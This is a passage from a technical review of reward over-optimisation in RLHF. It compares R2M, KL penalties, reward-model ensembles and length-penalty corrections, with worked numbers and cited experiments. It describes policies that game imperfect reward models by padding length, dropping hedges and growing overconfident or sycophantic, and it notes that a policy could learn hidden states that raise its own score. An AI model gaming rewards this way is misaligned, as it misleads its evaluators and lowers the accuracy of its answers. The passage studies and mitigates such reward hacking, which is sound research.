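R2M did best on both tasks. The hidden states seem to matter, since replacing them with random noise of the same size lowered the chat win rate to 26.4%. The reward model in the fourth row, which was trained only on its own scores, helped slightly with chat but did over eight points worse than a frozen one on summaries. Its training pairs contain no new judgments, so if it already ranks a bad response first, an update reinforces the mistake.

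R2M draws its pairs from its own scores in the same way, and it is less clear why it avoids the problem this can cause. After training with the Llama policy, it predicted held-out preferences with 78.6% accuracy, compared with 72.3% for the frozen model. The policy's hidden states may contain information about good answers that the reward model lacked. But those states come from the policy being scored, and a policy trained for much longer might learn hidden states that raise its score without improving its answers. AlpacaEval's judge could also share the reward model's weaknesses.

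### The KL penalty as early stopping

Developers usually limit a policy with a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues tried penalties of several strengths on a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner. But at any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty, so training without one and stopping earlier would have worked equally well.

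With a penalty, the policy earned more proxy reward at the same divergence, presumably because the penalty discourages changes that don't raise the reward. The gold score was no higher, so the gap between the two scores grew. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, but they warn that the finding could be very sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves from the previous policy. This seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, and they don't know why.

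With a penalty that works like early stopping, the developer chooses the penalty's strength instead of when to stop, and the proxy reward is no more useful for making that choice. A KL penalty also treats all movement away from the reference policy alike, whether or not the reward model is reliable for the new behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty at least penalises behaviour more heavily when the reference policy rarely shows it.

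### Reward models that disagree

A more selective approach is to identify where the reward model is unsure. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) illustrates the problem with an example of two responses, one of which has a slightly higher but far less certain score. Ordinary reinforcement learning and DPO both treat the difference as real. The problem gets worse when there are more responses to choose from. Suppose a hundred poorly tested responses all have a true reward of 0, and their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of these scores will average about 2.5, so the policy will usually choose that response over a well-tested one with a true reward of 2.

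In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) measured uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same response. They trained five models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The five scores should be similar where the training comparisons determine the reward well, and should differ on unfamiliar responses because they depend more on the random starting values there.

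There are several ways to turn five scores into one. Suppose the models give response A scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1, and all give response B a score of 2. The mean favours A, by 3 to 2. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score, which favours B, by 2 to −1. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation uses

mean − λ × variance.

The variance of A's scores is 4, so with λ = 0.5 A gets 3 − 2 = 1 and B still gets 2. Under either cautious rule, a low score from one model is enough to stop the policy from moving towards A.

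Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design with openly available models. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and most of the proxy reward models had 44 million. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among people. They tested best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats from the initial policy. At that n, generating and scoring the answers to 1,000 prompts took about 700 A100 GPU-hours.

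With best-of-N, neither cautious rule led to over-optimisation, but using the ensemble's mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result of optimising a single reward model. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable effect on performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, and the resulting policy was considerably worse.

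The changes in the scores during PPO training also fit the explanation. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy trained on their mean, so the policy was moving toward responses that the models scored less consistently. The variance grew by only about 20% with the variance penalty.

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. If all five models have learned to reward length, they may all give a padded answer a 4. The variance is then zero, and the lowest score is as wrong as the mean. Coste and colleagues trained every member on the same data and started from the same pretrained language model, which makes shared errors likely. Their experiment was still an easy test of the method, because the clean labels came from the gold model and the noise was random, so there was no systematic human bias for the members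 to share.

Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) also found that ensembles help with both best-of-N and PPO, but that the members can fail in the same way. In the words of their paper's title, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eisenstein and colleagues also found that taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble is too small or its members are too alike. In that case, taking the lowest score gives up some improvement without providing much protection.

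### How much caution is too much

Hahami and colleagues derive a formula that contains all three rules. Imagine an opponent who may give more weight to the ensemble's low scores, but pays b for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The opponent wants to make the average score plus this payment as low as possible. The calculation is the one behind DPO with the signs reversed, and the lowest achievable value is

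cautious reward = −b × ln(average of e^(−score/b)).

When b is very large, the opponent can't afford to change the weights, and the result is the mean. When b is close to zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula simplifies to

mean − variance/(2b),

which is uncertainty-weighted optimisation with λ = 1/(2b).

The scores from a real ensemble may not be normally distributed, and when they aren't, the simple version can be badly wrong. The table applies both versions to response A, whose scores are 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1.

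| b | Full formula | Mean − variance/(2b) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −7.00 |

At b = 0.2 the variance penalty gives a score of −7, although the lowest score from the five models was −1. No weighted average of the five scores could be that low. A policy trained on such a reward would avoid good responses just because the models disagree about how good they are. At b = 1 the same approximation gives too small a penalty.

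Hahami and colleagues still recommend the simple version as a default, because it is hard to infer the shape of a distribution from a handful of scores. With five models, even the variance estimate has a standard error of about 71% of its value.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting b equal to the weight of the KL penalty, so that the developer has one less number to choose. With the KL weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, this would make λ equal to 50, but Coste and colleagues got good results with λ = 0.1 and found that most reasonable values worked. Hahami and colleagues say that the two weights need not be equal, and that choosing λ freely may make up for an ensemble whose disagreement doesn't match its real errors. Their paper contains no experiments, so the suggestion remains untested.

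The case for caution also depends on an assumption about what uncertainty means. Hahami and colleagues show that a different assumption, that e^(reward/b) is the probability that a response is right, gives a score of mean + variance/(2b) when the reward is normally distributed. Uncertain responses then earn a bonus because some of them may be excellent. This bonus would make sense if new labels could soon correct the errors, but with a frozen reward model it would push the policy toward the responses whose rewards are most uncertain.

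### A length penalty that moved the problem

Since an ensemble misses errors that its members share, developers often correct such errors directly. Length is the usual target. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-Reward-V2 and subtracted a penalty for length:

corrected reward = reward − λ × tokens/100.

They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs of 600 steps for each.

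| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with open-ended questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers became shorter, as intended. The policy also became more confident and much less accurate, and its confidence became a worse predictor of whether it was right. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success.

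Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, and hedging makes answers longer. Once length is penalized, dropping phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" raises the reward both by removing the hedge and by shortening the answer. This explains the rise in confidence well but the drop in accuracy less well, because the penalty may have removed words that helped the model reach the right answer. The experiment covers one policy and one reward model, and it doesn't separate these causes.

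Other biases, such as sycophancy, are also correlated with length. The researchers studied 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the post. Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment, although a length penalty might be expected to encourage it by favoring shorter responses.

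They also retested two published length corrections by using the corrected rewards for best-of-N selection. One correction estimates how the reward rises with length across a whole dataset and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04.

That figure pools all the prompts, while a policy chooses only among responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models gave shorter responses higher scores after the correction, and for three of them the correlation between score and length was larger in absolute value than before. On school-level mathematics problems, all five reward models gave longer responses higher scores. The quality of the selected responses fell in some cases and rose in others, and with one reward model, accuracy in mathematics dropped by 3.6 points.

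### Why a fixed sample can't certify a correction

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed audit sample can reliably distinguish a real correction from a displaced bias. They prove this by constructing four cases that look identical on the sample but turn out differently in training.

We describe each response by its length, confidence and quality, all measured in standard deviations from the average. The true reward is quality. The learned reward is length + confidence + quality, and the correction subtracts length. In the audit sample, the three features are uncorrelated.

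In the reference policy they may be correlated. If its features are normally distributed, training under a KL penalty raises the average of each feature by the sum of its correlations with the rewarded features, divided by β. A feature's correlation with itself counts as 1. Taking length out of the reward therefore changes the results of training by

change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence)/β

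change in quality = −(correlation of length and quality)/β.

The table shows the four reference policies with β = 1. The proof allows any small positive number in place of the 0.1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Real correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
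| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Displaced bias |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the first case, the reference policy's longer responses are worse, so rewarding length lowered quality and removing that reward helps. In the last case, the longer responses are better, so the same correction does harm. The audit sample, the learned reward and the correction are the same in all four cases, so every score computed from them is also the same, including accuracy, win rates and any measure of how strongly the reward depends on length. Knowing the true quality of every response in the sample would not help the developer tell the cases apart.

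A shift in either direction counts as a displaced bias by definition, and in the third case confidence falls. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 instead. That is closer to the Llama experiment, where longer answers presumably hedged more.

The theorem shows that an audit can mislead, but not how often. It also requires the audit sample to differ from the reference policy's own output, as public benchmarks do. If the sample comes from the reference policy and β is known, the developer can weight each response by e^(reward/β) to estimate what training would produce. This works for light training but becomes unreliable once the trained policy mostly produces responses that were rare in the sample.

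Correcting a reward model usually changes the spread of its rewards, and ranking tests can't detect this either. A policy trained on the corrected rewards may therefore behave differently only because training optimized it less strongly. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread before and after the correction.

The test that works is to train one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then compare them on true quality and on the features that the correction wasn't meant to change. If quality has risen and the other features haven't moved, the correction is real. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this test always identifies the right outcome, which isn't surprising, because it measures the quantities that define the outcomes. Choosing the features is harder. They recommend at least length, confidence and sycophancy, but a bias could move to a feature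 that nobody measured. The test also compares averages, so it could miss a policy that becomes overconfident on some questions and timid on others.

They then looked for this evidence in 30 published works on removing biases from preference learning, and none reported it. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the researchers' own retests. Another 12 tested a trained or optimised policy and found an improvement, but didn't report what happened to a stated set of other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured the policy's confidence after a correction. Many of these corrections may work well, but their published results can't rule out that the bias has moved.

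### What the remedies cost

Fresh labels take the most human time. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues' contractors took, 6,800 Atari comparisons need six to nine hours per game. Demonstrations can reduce this time, and in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments they typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Text takes longer to judge. Four rounds of 10,000 comparisons would cost $52,000 to $62,000 at Banerjee and colleagues' estimate, and the judges would have to be available whenever a round ended. A fixed budget can be spread over only so many rounds, because Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. R2M avoids the fresh labels and adds little computation, but the developer loses a fixed standard for comparing early and late policies.

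The KL penalty needs no labels and little computation, but it limits how much the policy can improve. So does any rule that stops training early to be safe, such as Karwowski and colleagues'.

Training and running an ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation as using one. Coste and colleagues found little benefit beyond four or five members, and they note that training several copies of a small model takes much less computation than pretraining a larger one. Ensembles of large reward models require more computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that even ensembles whose members differ only in a small set of added weights take extra memory and computation, and seeks to measure uncertainty with a single trained reward model. Hahami and colleagues favour replacing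 only the last layer with a probability distribution, which gives a mean and a variance in one pass. A single model of this kind can still assign low variance to errors it learned from its comparison data.

Subtracting a length penalty takes almost no work, but checking the result requires training runs and human comparisons of the policies' responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least two reference policies from different model families. Training each on both the original and the corrected reward takes at least four runs. With 400 comparisons for each reference policy, the standard error of a win rate is 2.5 percentage points, and the 800 comparisons would cost a little over $1,000. Best-of-N selection can replace the training runs, but it shows the correction's effect only under light optimisation.
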